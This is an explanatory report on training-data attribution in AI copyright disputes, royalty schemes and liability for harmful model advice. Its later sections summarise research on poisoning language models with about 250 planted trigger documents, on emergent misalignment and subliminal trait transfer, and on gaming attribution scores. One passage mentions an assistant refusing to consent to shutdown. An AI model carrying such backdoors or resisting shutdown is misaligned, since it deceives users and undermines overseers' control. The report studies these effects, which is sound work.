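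Courts also disagree about whether it matters that a model has memorised a work if users never see the text. The Munich court looked at what the model could do without the filters that OpenAI had added to ChatGPT. In *Bartz*, Alsup assumed that Claude's underlying models kept compressed copies of the books. He appeared to think this was unimportant, given that filters checked the models' output to users and the authors did not claim that anyone had received an infringing copy.

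*Concord v. Anthropic* involves a model's ability both to recite works and to compete with them. Universal Music, Concord and ABKCO sued in 2023 over songs by artists such as Beyoncé and the Rolling Stones, according to The News International's *Anthropic faces its next fair use test over song lyrics* (2026). PayAuthors' *Music publishers ask Judge Lee to rule that Anthropic infringed lyrics* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the publishers asked Judge Eumi Lee to rule that Anthropic had infringed the lyrics of 499 songs, both in training Claude and in Claude's outputs.

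Anthropic responded that training on the lyrics was fair use and that users cause any outputs containing them, according to PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026). The second argument is about who caused the output by requesting it, rather than which song influenced it. OpenAI had made a similar argument in Munich and lost, because the judges held the company responsible for what its models produced in answer to simple prompts.

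EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026) reports that Lee heard arguments on 21 October 2026 but did not rule that day. The hearing also covered the publishers' claim that Claude can produce competing work, the kind of harm for which the *Kadrey* plaintiffs had offered almost no evidence. Lee appeared open to the fair use defence and suggested that "mash-up" lyrics might qualify, according to Law360's *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*. At a later hearing, she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" and complained that she could not get clear answers about the categories of output in dispute, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*.

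Those categories affect what the publishers would have to prove. A verse that Claude repeats word for word points to one song, which the publishers could identify by reading the output. A mash-up may point to several songs, and a new song in a familiar style may depend slightly on thousands. For the new song, the publishers would need either an attribution method or a comparison like Chhabria's, which treats all the lyrics as one group.

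The number of songs at stake could also grow. A federal judge in California dismissed music publishers' claims against Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, over more than 20,000 songs, but allowed the publishers to amend their complaint, according to Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*.

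## Can attribution scores decide what contributors are paid?

A songwriter who licenses her music to an AI company doesn't have to prove infringement, but someone still has to calculate her payment. Deng and colleagues propose using attribution scores in a scheme called Generative Content ID, named after the YouTube software that recognises a song in the background of a video and sends the video's revenue to the song's owner. YouTube can measure how long the song plays, but a generated song contains no recording to time, so the scheme would instead use each training piece's estimated influence on the generated song.

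### From a generated song to a royalty

The scheme has three steps:

1. The music service pools its income from subscriptions, advertising and licences.
2. It records how much people use each generated song, for example by counting streams.
3. An attribution method scores the training pieces for each generated song, and their owners divide the money that the song brings in.

If a ballad gets 2% of the credit for a generated song that earns the owners $100, the ballad's owner receives $2. A 0.1% share of the credit for a hit that earns them $10,000 brings in another $10. Deng and colleagues prefer this arrangement to a one-off fee because a songwriter's income would grow with the service.

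The scheme needs scores that match the results of retraining. Deng and colleagues tested TRAK and LoGra, which both estimate influence from compressed gradients, on a model trained on piano performances and another trained on pop songs. For each model, they calculated the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of removing groups of pieces. For the pop model, they also tried three software measures of musical similarity between pieces.

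| Scoring method | Piano model | Pop model |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Musical similarity | Not reported | 0.01 to 0.07 |
| TRAK | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| LoGra | 0.35 | 0.41 |

TRAK and LoGra did far better than random scores. Their correlations were also higher than the roughly 0.25 that Ilyas and Engstrom found for TRAK on an image classifier.

A correlation of 0.41 is still low for setting one musician's pay. If the effects follow a bell curve, LoGra ranks two groups of pieces correctly about 64% of the time. Suppose it is equally accurate for single pieces, and the service pays the owners of the 500 highest-scoring pieces out of 28,000. Only about one in eight of the 500 pieces that mattered most to a generated song would earn anything from it, though that is seven times as many as random selection would give.

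The measured correlation might understate how accurate real payments would be. Chance differences between training runs lower it even if the scores are right, and errors in a musician's scores may partly cancel over many generated songs, unless they favour the same pieces every time. Both test models generate music as symbols, whereas Suno appears to generate sound directly.

### Influence that listeners cannot hear

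The near-zero correlations in the table are evidence against basing royalties on resemblance, even though copyright disputes usually depend on how alike two works are. Deng and colleagues found that, on average, a training piece's resemblance to a generated song barely predicted what would happen if they removed the piece.

Listeners compared 20 generated songs with training pieces from different places in the rankings, and rated the resemblance of each pair from 1 to 5. Their ratings broadly agreed with the software's. The few training pieces with the highest attribution scores tended to sound like the generated music, so resemblance can pick out the most obvious sources.

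Measuring resemblance misses the "hidden influencers", pieces that sound unlike the generated music but whose removal made the model less likely to generate it. A royalty based on resemblance would pay their owners little or nothing. It could also pay owners whose pieces sounded like a generated song but had made the model less likely to generate it.

The retraining confirmed the influence of the hidden influencers only as a group. Some pieces may have been in the group only because LoGra overestimated their effect. A songwriter could not check her attribution score by listening, either. If her royalty statement credited her with part of a song that sounded nothing like her work, or gave her nothing for a song that sounded like it, she would need access to the model and its training data to check the figure. Deng and colleagues therefore want regulators to require developers to provide that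 access.

### The same scores, different incomes

Even with perfect scores, a service would have to choose how to turn them into payments. Deng and colleagues simulated three rules for dividing the income from 500 generated songs among 28,000 training pieces. Each rule divides a song's income among only the K pieces that score highest for it. One rule divides it equally, another in proportion to the pieces' scores, and the last by rank, so that the second-ranked piece gets half as much as the first, the third-ranked gets a third as much as the first, and so on.

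If K is 500 and a song earns the owners $100, equal shares are 20 cents each. Under the rank rule, the top-ranked piece gets $14.72 and the lowest-ranked gets about 3 cents. The table shows how much of the total went to the best-paid 1% of training pieces.

| Pieces paid per song (K) | Equal shares | In proportion to scores | By rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.6% | 59.6% | 59.6% |
| 10 | 13.0% | 14.7% | 22.7% |
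| 100 | 4.3% | 5.1% | 13.7% |
| 500 | 2.6% | 3.2% | 10.8% |

With only one winner per song, at most 500 pieces can earn money from 500 songs, so more than 98% of the pieces earn nothing. With 500 winners per song and $1 million to divide, the 280 best-paid pieces would average about $93 each under equal shares and $386 under the rank rule. The attribution scores are the same under both rules, so the payment rule alone causes the fourfold difference. Deng and colleagues say a service can use this choice to balance rewarding the most influential pieces against paying more people.

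The simulation treats each piece as if it had a separate owner, so it does not show how unequal the incomes of musicians or record labels would be.

Whether to pool subscription fees is another choice that doesn't depend on influence. Suppose two subscribers each pay $10 a month, and one plays 90 generated songs while the other plays 10. If the service pools the money, as Spotify does, it allocates $18 of the $20 based on the first subscriber's songs. If it allocates each subscriber's fee based only on the songs that person played, as SoundCloud does, each person's songs determine where $10 goes. Generative Content ID could use either method.

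### How a developer could reduce its bill

A developer has an interest in paying creators less, even if a royalty also gives them and the service a common interest in growth, as Deng and colleagues assume. In *FU-AUTHOR*, Keating, Torp and colleagues (2026) tested whether a developer could pay less without breaking the scheme's rules. They imagined an honest outside auditor with genuine copies of the books and access to the same model customers use. The developer cannot see the auditor's scores or know which method produces them, and can only keep training its own model.

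The researchers trained a very small language model, with about 11 million parameters, on twenty popular books from Project Gutenberg. Five books represented text the developer could use for free, and the other fifteen represented books whose authors must receive royalties. The model wrote continuations of 200 passages. At five points in each continuation, the researchers split the payment equally among the 1,000 training examples with the highest attribution scores. At first, the fifteen authors received 72 cents of every dollar.

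The researchers then trained the model further on the authors' books. In stronger versions of the test, they also made it unlearn the free books by reversing the usual training step, which made it worse at predicting them. The table shows averages over five ways of choosing the free books.

| Further training | Cut in authors' pay, TRAK | Cut in authors' pay, LoGra | Accuracy on authors' unseen text | Passages an AI judge matched to the right book |
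|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 68.1% | 67.4% |
| On the authors' books | 9.1% | 6.9% | 60.5% | 82.4% |
| Same, plus mild unlearning of free books | 35.8% | 15.3% | 58.0% | 79.2% |
| Same, plus stronger unlearning | 62.5% | 16.7% | 48.4% | 82.1% |

The cuts happened because these methods compare gradients, which shrink as a model learns a text well and has less to correct. Further training on the authors' books therefore shrank the gradients for those books, while unlearning the free books made their gradients grow. A passage by a paid author and a free passage might begin with the same score. If the first gradient halves and the second doubles, with no change in direction, the free passage then scores four times as high as the author's. It can then take the author's place on the list of paid examples, even though the developer has trained the model more on the author's work.

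In one demonstration, the researchers trained a model on only two scripts, *Star Wars* and *Romeo and Juliet*, then applied both kinds of further training. George Lucas's share of the payment for a passage about Luke and the Death Star fell from 45 to 10 cents in the dollar under TRAK.

It is less clear that the developer kept the benefit of the work it was no longer paying for. After the strongest manipulation, the model's accuracy at predicting characters in unseen text from the authors' books fell from 68.1% to 48.4%. Keating and colleagues suspect that further training made the model fit the particular passages it had seen at the expense of more general patterns.

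Their claim that the model kept its value therefore depends on the AI judge, GPT-4o, which read each generated passage and chose which of the twenty books it sounded most like. A model that repeated characters' names and favourite phrases could do well on that test while writing worse. Few companies would accept such a large loss of accuracy to save on royalties.

Further training on the authors' books alone is a more realistic threat, since developers already do this kind of training. It cut the authors' pay by only 7% to 9% and still lowered accuracy by almost eight percentage points. The experiment is good evidence that scores can change for reasons unrelated to authors' contributions, but weak evidence that a commercial developer could profit from this. Keating and colleagues do not claim that every payment scheme based on attribution has this flaw, and they plan to test much larger models.

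One possible defence is to make all gradients the same length before comparing them. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) does this at each layer of an image model, so that examples with large gradients cannot dominate the results. This should weaken the effect that Keating and colleagues exploited, although they tested only TRAK and LoGra. But it also removes real differences in how strongly examples influenced the model, which a royalty is supposed to reflect.

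The same work suggests that speed may soon matter less than accuracy. Liu and colleagues trained a tool to imitate the rankings of their slower method. The tool can trace a generated image in milliseconds, less time than the model takes to make it.

In the experiment, the developer saves money because each dollar is divided between the authors and the free books, and it doesn't have to pay out the free books' share. A contract could address this incentive more directly by setting the authors' total in advance as a percentage of revenue and using the scores only to divide it among them. Moving credit to free text would then save nothing. The developer could still favour some authors over others, which would matter if it owned some of the books or had cheaper deals with certain publishers.

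### How a supplier could increase its share

Contributors have the opposite incentive. An owner can raise her Shapley share by copying her own page, but other manipulations leave no copies for the payer to find. Keating and colleagues describe earlier research in which making a model worse at predicting chosen examples raised the payment for them. Under such a scheme, a supplier could earn more by submitting material that the model finds hard to learn, whether or not it is any good.

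*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (Gao, Hui and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that several organisations train together without sharing their data, as hospitals might do to protect patients' records. Each organisation trains the current model on its own data and sends the resulting changes to a central server, which combines them and estimates how much each organisation contributed.

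Gao and colleagues designed an attack in which one dishonest participant adds a small amount of artificial data to its own. The artificial data covers categories missing from the participant's real data and produces changes that look normal to the server. The attack raised the participant's measured contribution and lowered the shares of most honest participants. The finished model was about as accurate as before, so a server that checked only accuracy would not detect the attack.

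Image owners could try something similar. Wang and colleagues warn that an owner might pad a catalogue with pictures that are AI-generated or that nobody owns. A collecting society could require proof of authorship, but it would then have to check that proof as well as the scores.

### Paying catalogues or counting works

Wang and colleagues propose paying each owner a Shapley share for their whole catalogue, which avoids scoring single items. They acknowledge that their measure of value, the log-probability of an output, is a substitute for the revenue each combination of catalogues would have earned, which nobody knows.

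The scheme also pays owners when none of them contributed much. In one test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on logos from Sprite, Starbucks, Vodafone and Google, then asked it for Coca-Cola and DHL logos. The four owners received nearly equal shares. Because the formula turns even tiny contributions into shares that add up to 100%, the four would divide a payment for pictures that had no particular connection to any of them. Wang and colleagues consider the near-equal split sensible, since no owner gets a disproportionate amount.

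To save computation, a service could calculate shares for a small sample of transactions and apply the average to the whole day's income. It would still need models trained on different combinations of catalogues. The method might therefore suit a few large record labels, but each label would need another rule for paying its musicians.

Paying the same amount for each work doesn't require a model. The settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* is the largest example. A flat payment depends only on how many eligible works somebody owns, so a composer with one opera receives as much as the writer of one advertising jingle. This rewards people for dividing a long work into short ones, but nobody can change the amount by retraining a model.

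### What the licences pay for

The Swedish collecting society STIM combines the two approaches. Desmarais (2025) reported for Euronews that STIM, acting for 100,000 artists, had signed what it called the world's first licence with an AI music company, Songfox. Songfox lets people generate compositions with AI and uses software from another company, Sureel, to trace them to earlier works. According to CDO Magazine, AI companies pay a mixture of licence fees and shares of their revenue.

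STIM divides the money for training equally among all the works in the licence, regardless of how much each work influences the output. It divides the money for generated music according to the attribution results. STIM calls attribution "relatively new and untested", and if the results are unreliable, it instead divides this money according to how the AI service used the works in training. At first, licensees must send STIM their attribution results every month so that it can evaluate the technology.

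Music Business Worldwide reports that STIM began with two start-ups and "a deliberately limited repertoire". The licence is therefore a trial of whether attribution can support payments. Much more money could be at stake later, as CISAC's *STIM launches world’s first collective AI music licence* includes a projection that generative AI music will be worth nearly $17 billion a year by 2028.

The trial's value depends on what Sureel measures. ArtistDirect's *Warner Music Group Acquires AI Attribution Startup Sureel AI* (2026) describes a patented system that breaks a work into its elements and records how AI models use them. If the system mainly finds elements that sound alike, the payments may have little to do with causal influence, since Deng and colleagues found that musical similarity barely predicted the results of retraining. STIM could test this by asking a licensee to retrain a small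 model without selected groups of songs and comparing the results with Sureel's scores.

Warner Music bought Sureel in June 2026. Sureel is to remain an independent platform for the whole industry, but Warner represents many of the artists and songwriters who could benefit from Sureel's calculations. Musicians outside Warner therefore have good reason to want someone independent of both companies to check those calculations.

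Canada's collecting society, SOCAN, is at an earlier stage. ArtistDirect's *SOCAN Partners with Musical AI to Secure Songwriter Rights in AI-Generated Music* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the society approved Musical AI as a supplier of attribution services. Creators must opt in, and Musical AI's reports can be used in royalty calculations. The two organisations will also test other tools, including one for recording creators' consent. Hypebot's headline, *SOCAN and Musical AI to Track (and Eventually Pay) Creators* (2026), places payment after tracking.

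Record companies have also made deals that start with a share of revenue. In September 2026 Suno launched new models with the music companies Warner, BMG and Believe. Axios' *Warner Music CEO says "creation-based" revenue for artists and songwriters* (2026) reports that Warner's artists and songwriters will share in the revenue from Suno's subscribers. With a revenue share, Suno can calculate how much it owes without tracing any songs. Warner then needs a rule for dividing its part, and that rule could use attribution, streaming figures or something else.

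Suno will retire its older models, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno v6 AI music models launch in partnership with Warner Music* (2026). This would complicate a royalty based on influence, because each attribution score applies to only one model. A songwriter's income could change each time the service replaced its model, even if customers kept asking for the same kind of music.

Symphonic, which distributes music by independent artists, also agreed a training licence with the AI company Sonilo in November 2026. The deal promises artists compensation, but Hypebot's *AI Companies Want Independent Music. This Time, They're Asking Permission* (2026) notes unresolved questions about royalties, consent and creative control.

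### India's compulsory licence

All these licences depend on owners agreeing to take part. In December 2025 an Indian government committee proposed a licence that owners could not refuse. According to Live Law's *Centre Proposes Mandatory Blanket Licence for AI Training on Copyrighted Works*, developers could train on any copyrighted work they could lawfully access, and the law would require them to pay royalties. The committee rejected both free use and voluntary licensing, as the European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *Generative AI & Copyright Licensing* (2025) explains.

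A body called CRCAT would administer the payments. BananaIP's *Use of copyright works for AI in India* describes royalties linked to a developer's revenue, some of them retrospective. Free Press Journal's *DPIIT Releases Draft Policy On AI Copyright, Proposes Hybrid Licensing Model* (2025) reports that developers would owe nothing until they launched a product commercially. A developer could therefore calculate its bill from its accounts, without attribution scores. CRCAT would still need a way to divide the money among owners.

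The proposal had stalled by the autumn of 2026, so no one was being paid under it. Hindustan Times' *Centre's AI and copyright committee falls silent, second paper overdue by months* (2026) reported in October that a second working paper, which the government had promised by February, was still not ready.

The Delhi High Court had meanwhile taken a different view in *ANI v. OpenAI*, a news agency's case against the maker of ChatGPT. *Not Memory, Just Retrieval* (Srinivas and Vinu, 2026) calls it the first Indian decision on whether training a language model infringes copyright. According to Thyagarajan's *Injunction against ChatGPT would hurt Indian AI development, users*, the court held that developing such models would become uneconomic if training required licences from many sources. That is a strong objection to thousands of separate negotiations but a weaker one to a single national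 licence, although the court also disagreed with the committee's paper.

### The case for a rough public rule

A rough rule might pay every eligible work the same amount, or pay by a published measure such as length or sales. Such a rule is plainly inaccurate, but so are payments based on the attribution scores now available.

Suppose that works differ in their true contributions, and that a fair payment would match each one. Paying every work the average amount produces an average squared error equal to the variance of the true contributions. If payments instead follow scores that have the same average and the same spread as the true contributions, then:

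average squared error = 2 × (1 − correlation) × variance of the true contributions

At a correlation of 0.41, paying by score would give an error of 1.18 times the variance, which is 18% more than the error from paying everyone equally. Paying by score is more accurate only when the scores' correlation with the true contributions is above 0.5.

The best combination would divide 59% of the money equally and 41% by score. Its error would be 0.83 times the variance, 17% less than under equal payment. These exact figures assume that results from a test on groups of pieces also apply to payments for single works, and scores averaged over many outputs could do better. But they show that a score can be informative and still be a poor basis for the whole payment. STIM's mixture of equal and influence-based payments makes sense for the same reason, whatever the right proportions are.

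A public rule is also easier to check and harder to manipulate. A songwriter who receives an equal share can confirm it by dividing the total by the number of works. To check an influence-based payment, she would need the model, the training data and an expert. A developer cannot lower an equal share by unlearning free text, and a company that owns attribution software cannot adjust the share to favour its own artists.

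Even with accurate scores, a public decision would still be needed on how much of the revenue goes to contributors, whether each output earns payment for one work or 500, and how steeply payments fall with rank. In Deng and colleagues' simulation, changing the last two raised the best-paid pieces' share from 2.6% to almost 60%. A private service could hide such choices in its settings, whereas a legislature or a collecting society can make them openly and hear objections. Levies on recording equipment have worked this way for decades.

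The main drawback of a rough rule is that it gives contributors little reason to produce especially useful work. If an AI-generated jingle earns the same as an original song, people will register many of them. The rule would need conditions on human authorship, minimum length and duplicates, and each would create disputes. A compulsory licence such as India's also takes away an owner's right to refuse, and for some artists no payment makes up for that loss.

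An equal payment would also not help a writer who wants to be credited by name. But a wrong credit could harm her reputation, and Wührl and colleagues describe attribution for language models as "still largely unsolved".

Attribution could improve a rough payment rule without setting each person's pay. A collecting society could group works into broad classes, such as film scores, folk songs and dance music, and fund tests that retrain the model without a large part of each class. The effects of large groups are easier to distinguish from chance, so the results could support different rates for different classes. The society could publish the rates and tests, then divide each class's money equally among its contributors. A hidden influencer would receive the same as everyone else in her class, which may be too little but is more than she would get from a rule based on resemblance.

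## Can attribution show who is to blame for harmful behaviour?

Suppose a chatbot advises a man with diabetes to skip some of his insulin doses, and he ends up in hospital. The model could have learned this advice in several ways. A saboteur may have planted it in the training data. The developer may have trained the model on a dataset full of bad medical advice. Or the model may have learned it from thousands of forum posts whose authors meant no harm.

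Tracing a model's harmful advice to particular training data would show, at most, what caused the advice. To blame someone, a court usually also has to find that the person was at fault, could have foreseen this kind of harm and had some control over whether it happened.

| Source of the bad advice | What tracing could add | What other evidence must show |
|---|---|---|
| Documents that a saboteur planted | Which documents taught the model the advice | Who planted them, and why |
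| A dataset that the developer chose | Which dataset, and which parts of it, mattered | What the developer knew or should have checked |
| Countless innocent texts | A long list of small influences | Whether the developer tested the model properly |

### A few hundred planted documents

A few hundred documents can change a large model's behaviour if someone writes them for that purpose. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch on data that included documents designed to make the models produce gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared and behave normally otherwise. A hundred of these documents were not enough, but about 250 worked at every model size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest models trained on more than twenty times as much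 clean text as the smallest.

The planted documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, or about 420,000 tokens, roughly the length of three novels. They had a large effect, unlike the single book that Meta's expert tested in *Kadrey*, because no other text in the data linked this phrase to this response.

The experiment used a harmless behaviour and models much smaller than today's leading ones. In a related test, further training on clean text slowly weakened a planted behaviour. Even so, the result limits what a developer can claim not to have foreseen. Earlier researchers had assumed that a saboteur would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which becomes impractical as datasets grow. A developer who has read the 2025 results can no longer rely on a large dataset for protection.

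An investigator would have to treat everything the saboteur planted as one contribution. If he planted 500 documents when 250 were enough, accurate leave-one-out scores would be near zero for each one, as they are for the copies of the software licence. Retraining without all 500 would show that together they caused the behaviour.

The saboteur's intention is easier to prove from his documents, messages and account records than from any attribution score. He also lacked full control, since the developer decided whether to collect his documents and how to screen them. But Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary tests can miss a behaviour that appears only after a particular phrase, so even a careful developer might release the model without noticing it.

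Gradient-based attribution may not be the best way to find planted data. Nautiyal tested it on training examples with deliberately wrong labels. The attribution scores ranked a mislabelled example above a correct one 79% of the time, but ranking examples by gradient size, which is simpler to calculate, did equally well. For planted trigger phrases, comparing the model's internal signals worked better than any attribution score, although Nautiyal withheld the figures because that run failed one of its checks.

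### From bad advice to bad character

Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad data, such as insecure computer code, can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. It is hard to trace because no single output defines a trait such as malice, and an influence function calculated for one output may reflect that output's wording rather than the trait.

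Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, changed what the influence function measures. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, and some combinations of these numbers rise when the model behaves maliciously. The researchers use such a combination as a measure of the trait, and replace the gradient of the loss on an output with the gradient of this measure:

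influence on a trait = ∇(strength of the trait)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

H is again the curvature of the loss, and z is the training example.

The researchers tested the method on four fine-tuning datasets covering opinions, medical advice, computer code and school mathematics. Half the examples in each were good and half were bad. One of the bad medical answers recommended skipping every third dose of insulin. They fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, ranked the examples by influence, removed the most influential ones and trained again. Another AI model then rated how "evil" or sycophantic the answers were, from 0 to 100.

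Removing the top examples substantially reduced the bad trait in every setting. Training on only the top 10–20% could produce a model considerably worse than one trained on the full dataset. With the insecure code, one model scored about 1 for "evil" when trained on the full dataset and roughly ten times as high when trained on only the selected part.

Kowal and colleagues conclude that a small fraction of the data can cause most of the harm. Their experiment gives stronger support to a weaker claim, that the method can separate good examples from bad ones. If it did so perfectly, the top 20% would contain only bad examples, and training on them would produce a worse model than training on an even mixture of good and bad ones, even if every bad example were equally harmful. They did observe that some bad examples were worse than others. The task was also much easier than finding 250 documents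 among hundreds of millions, because bad examples made up half of the dataset.

If a developer chose a bad dataset, this kind of tracing can show which dataset mattered, but not what the developer knew at the time. A score calculated after the injury also can't prove that anyone could have foreseen the harm. A simpler method in the same study is more useful for judging foreseeability because a developer can use it before any fine-tuning. It measures how strongly each training text activates the trait in the original model. This method checked 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for a standard influence function. At that speed, it would check a million examples in about 16 hours.

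A developer who skipped such an easy check might struggle to argue that it took reasonable care. But the check is not reliable enough to settle the matter. It worked well when the bad data resembled the bad behaviour, as the medical advice did, but sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes.

### Harm from data that looks harmless

The data responsible for a behaviour may have no visible connection with it. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) tried to explain subliminal learning, an effect reported in 2025. They instructed one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal and then had it continue lists of random numbers. After discarding answers that contained anything but numbers, they fine-tuned a second model, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining lists. In one version, the student mentioned wolves in up to 50% of its answers to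 questions such as what its favourite animal was, compared with 9% before fine-tuning.

Neither a reader nor a text search would find anything about wolves in the number lists. Other researchers, whose work Nief and colleagues describe, traced the effect to the places where the teacher and the student would have chosen different numbers. The effect vanished when training ignored those places. Finding those places requires both models, so an investigator with only the data could not repeat the analysis.

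The effect is also fragile. It appeared when engineers fine-tuned a small set of added parameters, a common shortcut called LoRA, but disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. It also depended on the hidden instruction that precedes a conversation. When Nief and colleagues removed the instruction they had used in training, the student mentioned wolves only 13% of the time. An expert who tested a suspect model under the wrong instruction could therefore report in good faith that the data had no effect.

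If a harmful trait spread this way, the most useful evidence would be a record of which model generated the data and what instructions it had received. The company that sold the data might not have known about the trait, so it would be hard to call the sale careless unless the company had reason to test for one.

Innocent authors are even further from blame. The author of the story about Hal, which Grosse and colleagues linked to an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down, did nothing wrong, could hardly have predicted how a company would use the story and had no say in the training. Perfect attribution scores for that author and ten thousand others would not change this. In contrast, the mill owners in *Warren v. Parkhurst* each knew that they were adding waste to the creek, and Paroline had committed a crime. The courts used aggregate causation to connect those wrongs to the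 harm, but it does not make an innocent contribution wrongful.

### Would a judge admit the score?

Suppose the injured man sues in a US federal court, and his expert uses attribution scores to argue that a particular dataset caused the insulin advice. Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the side that calls an expert to show that the testimony will probably help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that its methods are reliable and that the expert has applied them reliably to the case. Judges also use factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. These include whether the method can be tested and has been, whether it has been peer reviewed, its error rate, the standards that control its use and how widely specialists accept it.

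Attribution does best on testing, because researchers can retrain a model and compare the result with the prediction. But good results on one model may not carry over to another. Nautiyal fine-tuned a small language model to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and the best method's predictions had a correlation of only about 0.07 with the results of retraining. Nautiyal suspects that the model already had most of the knowledge it needed and barely depended on any single example. The man's expert would need tests on the chatbot itself or on a very similar model.

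The error rate is a bigger problem. A rank correlation does not show how often a method picks the wrong document, and that rate has to be extremely low when the responsible documents are rare. Suppose 250 of the 100 million documents in a training set are planted, and a method flags all of them and 1% of the others. It would flag about a million documents that were not planted, so only about 1 in 4,000 flagged documents would be planted.

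The expert has to choose the method, the loss, the amount of damping and the number of models, and there is no agreed standard for making these choices. Different methods often rank the same data differently, so a judge would want to know whether the expert had tried other methods first.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes comparison with retraining as a widely accepted way to evaluate attribution methods. Accepting this test does not mean accepting any method's score as proof that one document caused one answer.

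A judge could therefore reasonably exclude the scores as proof of causation but admit a retraining experiment based on them. The expert would use the scores to choose which data to remove, train several models with and without that data, and report how often each group gave the dangerous advice. The jury would then hear about an observed difference between models. Such an experiment is affordable when the suspect data came from fine-tuning, but rarely when it came from the much larger original training set.

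### The stalled rule on AI evidence

A proposed rule of evidence, Rule 707, would change little for such an expert. Furman, a federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts the rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that Rule 702 already applies when an expert relies on AI to reach a conclusion. Rule 707 would cover AI output that a party presents without an expert, for example through a technician who ran the system but doesn't know how it works. One of Furman's examples of AI evidence is a program that compares two works of art for similarity, which is close to what some attribution companies sell.

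After mixed public comments, the committee decided in May 2026 not to advance the rule. Its revised draft would keep Rule 702's four requirements and ordinarily require an expert to explain how the AI system produced its result. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled an October 2026 symposium on whether the rule is necessary, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

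The gap matters mainly for claimants or companies who want to show a jury a printed attribution report without calling a witness to defend it. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem* (2026) summarises an article by Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor who thinks the existing rules are mostly adequate. He sees the same weakness, since no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT had identified the culprit.

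### What outsiders can find out

The injured man's expert may be unable to calculate a score, because the developer holds the model, the training data and the records of the training run. Zhang and colleagues tested what an outsider could do with the training data but not the model. The outsider trains a substitute model on the data and calculates TRAK scores from it. The table shows how well those scores predicted the effects of changing the real model's training data, as measured by the linear datamodeling score.

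| Real model | Substitute with the same design | Smaller substitute from the same family | Very different substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, an image classifier | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Music Transformer, a music generator | 0.46 | 0.45 | Not tested |
| GPT-2, a language model | 0.17 | 0.16 | Not tested |

An outsider who knows the general type of model can do almost as well as one who knows its exact design, but a wrong guess about the type can ruin the result. Training the substitute model to imitate the real model's answers barely improved the scores. This is a problem for anyone investigating a service such as Suno, which Zhang and colleagues give as an example of a system that outsiders can use but whose design they don't know.

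Even the best result for GPT-2 is weak evidence about a particular document. Zhang and colleagues also found that GPT-2 gave slightly better scores before it was fine-tuned on the dataset than after. That is useful for someone choosing training data but a problem for a claimant, because the scores seem to reflect how this kind of model generally responds to the data rather than what happened in the model that gave the advice.

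All these experiments also assume that the outsider has the complete training data. The summary of training data that the EU's AI Act requires is not enough to train a substitute model. Without the data, an outsider can try to work out whether a particular document was in the training set, but cannot compare its influence with that of the other documents.

### Making the developer explain

Courts could respond by ordering disclosure or by changing who has to prove what. *Interrogating LLM design under a fair learning doctrine* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes both for copyright cases. Once an author had shown that a developer copied her work, the developer would have to show that its training decisions did not substantially increase the model's memorisation of copyrighted text. If the developer provided records and a reasonable analysis, the author would have to identify a specific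 unfair decision or a gap in the analysis. If the developer refused to disclose a decision, the court could presume infringement.

The same procedure could apply to personal injury. The injured man would show that the chatbot gave the dangerous advice and that he followed it. The developer would then have to disclose its data sources, safety tests and training records, and explain why its choices had not made such advice more likely. In *Summers v. Tice*, the court required each hunter to prove that he had not fired the shot that caused the injury. The case for placing this burden on the developer is stronger than it was for the hunters, because the developer has information the claimant lacks.

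Since attribution evidence is often inconclusive, moving the burden of proof to the developer could decide many cases. It would give developers a reason to keep better records, but it could also make a careful developer pay for harm that its decisions did not cause.

Wei and colleagues used a good record of training data to measure how documents affected a model without retraining it. The creators of Pythia, an openly available language model, trained it on a collection in which some sources appeared up to three times, and held back a random selection of documents from each source. Wei and colleagues compared the included documents with the held-back ones and found that including and repeating a document had little effect on how well the model memorised it. This comparison could replace retraining because chance alone had decided which documents were held back.

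Holding back a few random documents suits the study of memorisation, because a researcher can test each document separately. It would not reveal what caused dangerous medical advice, which is a behaviour of the whole model. To find the cause, a developer would need to compare models trained with and without each major dataset. Wei and colleagues note that Meta ran additional experiments of this kind in *Kadrey*, so a court could reasonably expect a large company to run them.

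### Responsibility without tracing

There is a good case for holding the developer responsible without tracing the data. The injured man has to connect his injury to the chatbot's advice, and the advice to something the developer did wrong, such as failing to test medical answers, ignoring complaints or releasing the model without adequate safeguards. None of these failures depends on which documents the model learned about insulin from. The developer chose the data, trained the model, decided to release it and can buy insurance, whereas the innocent authors could do nothing to prevent the harm.

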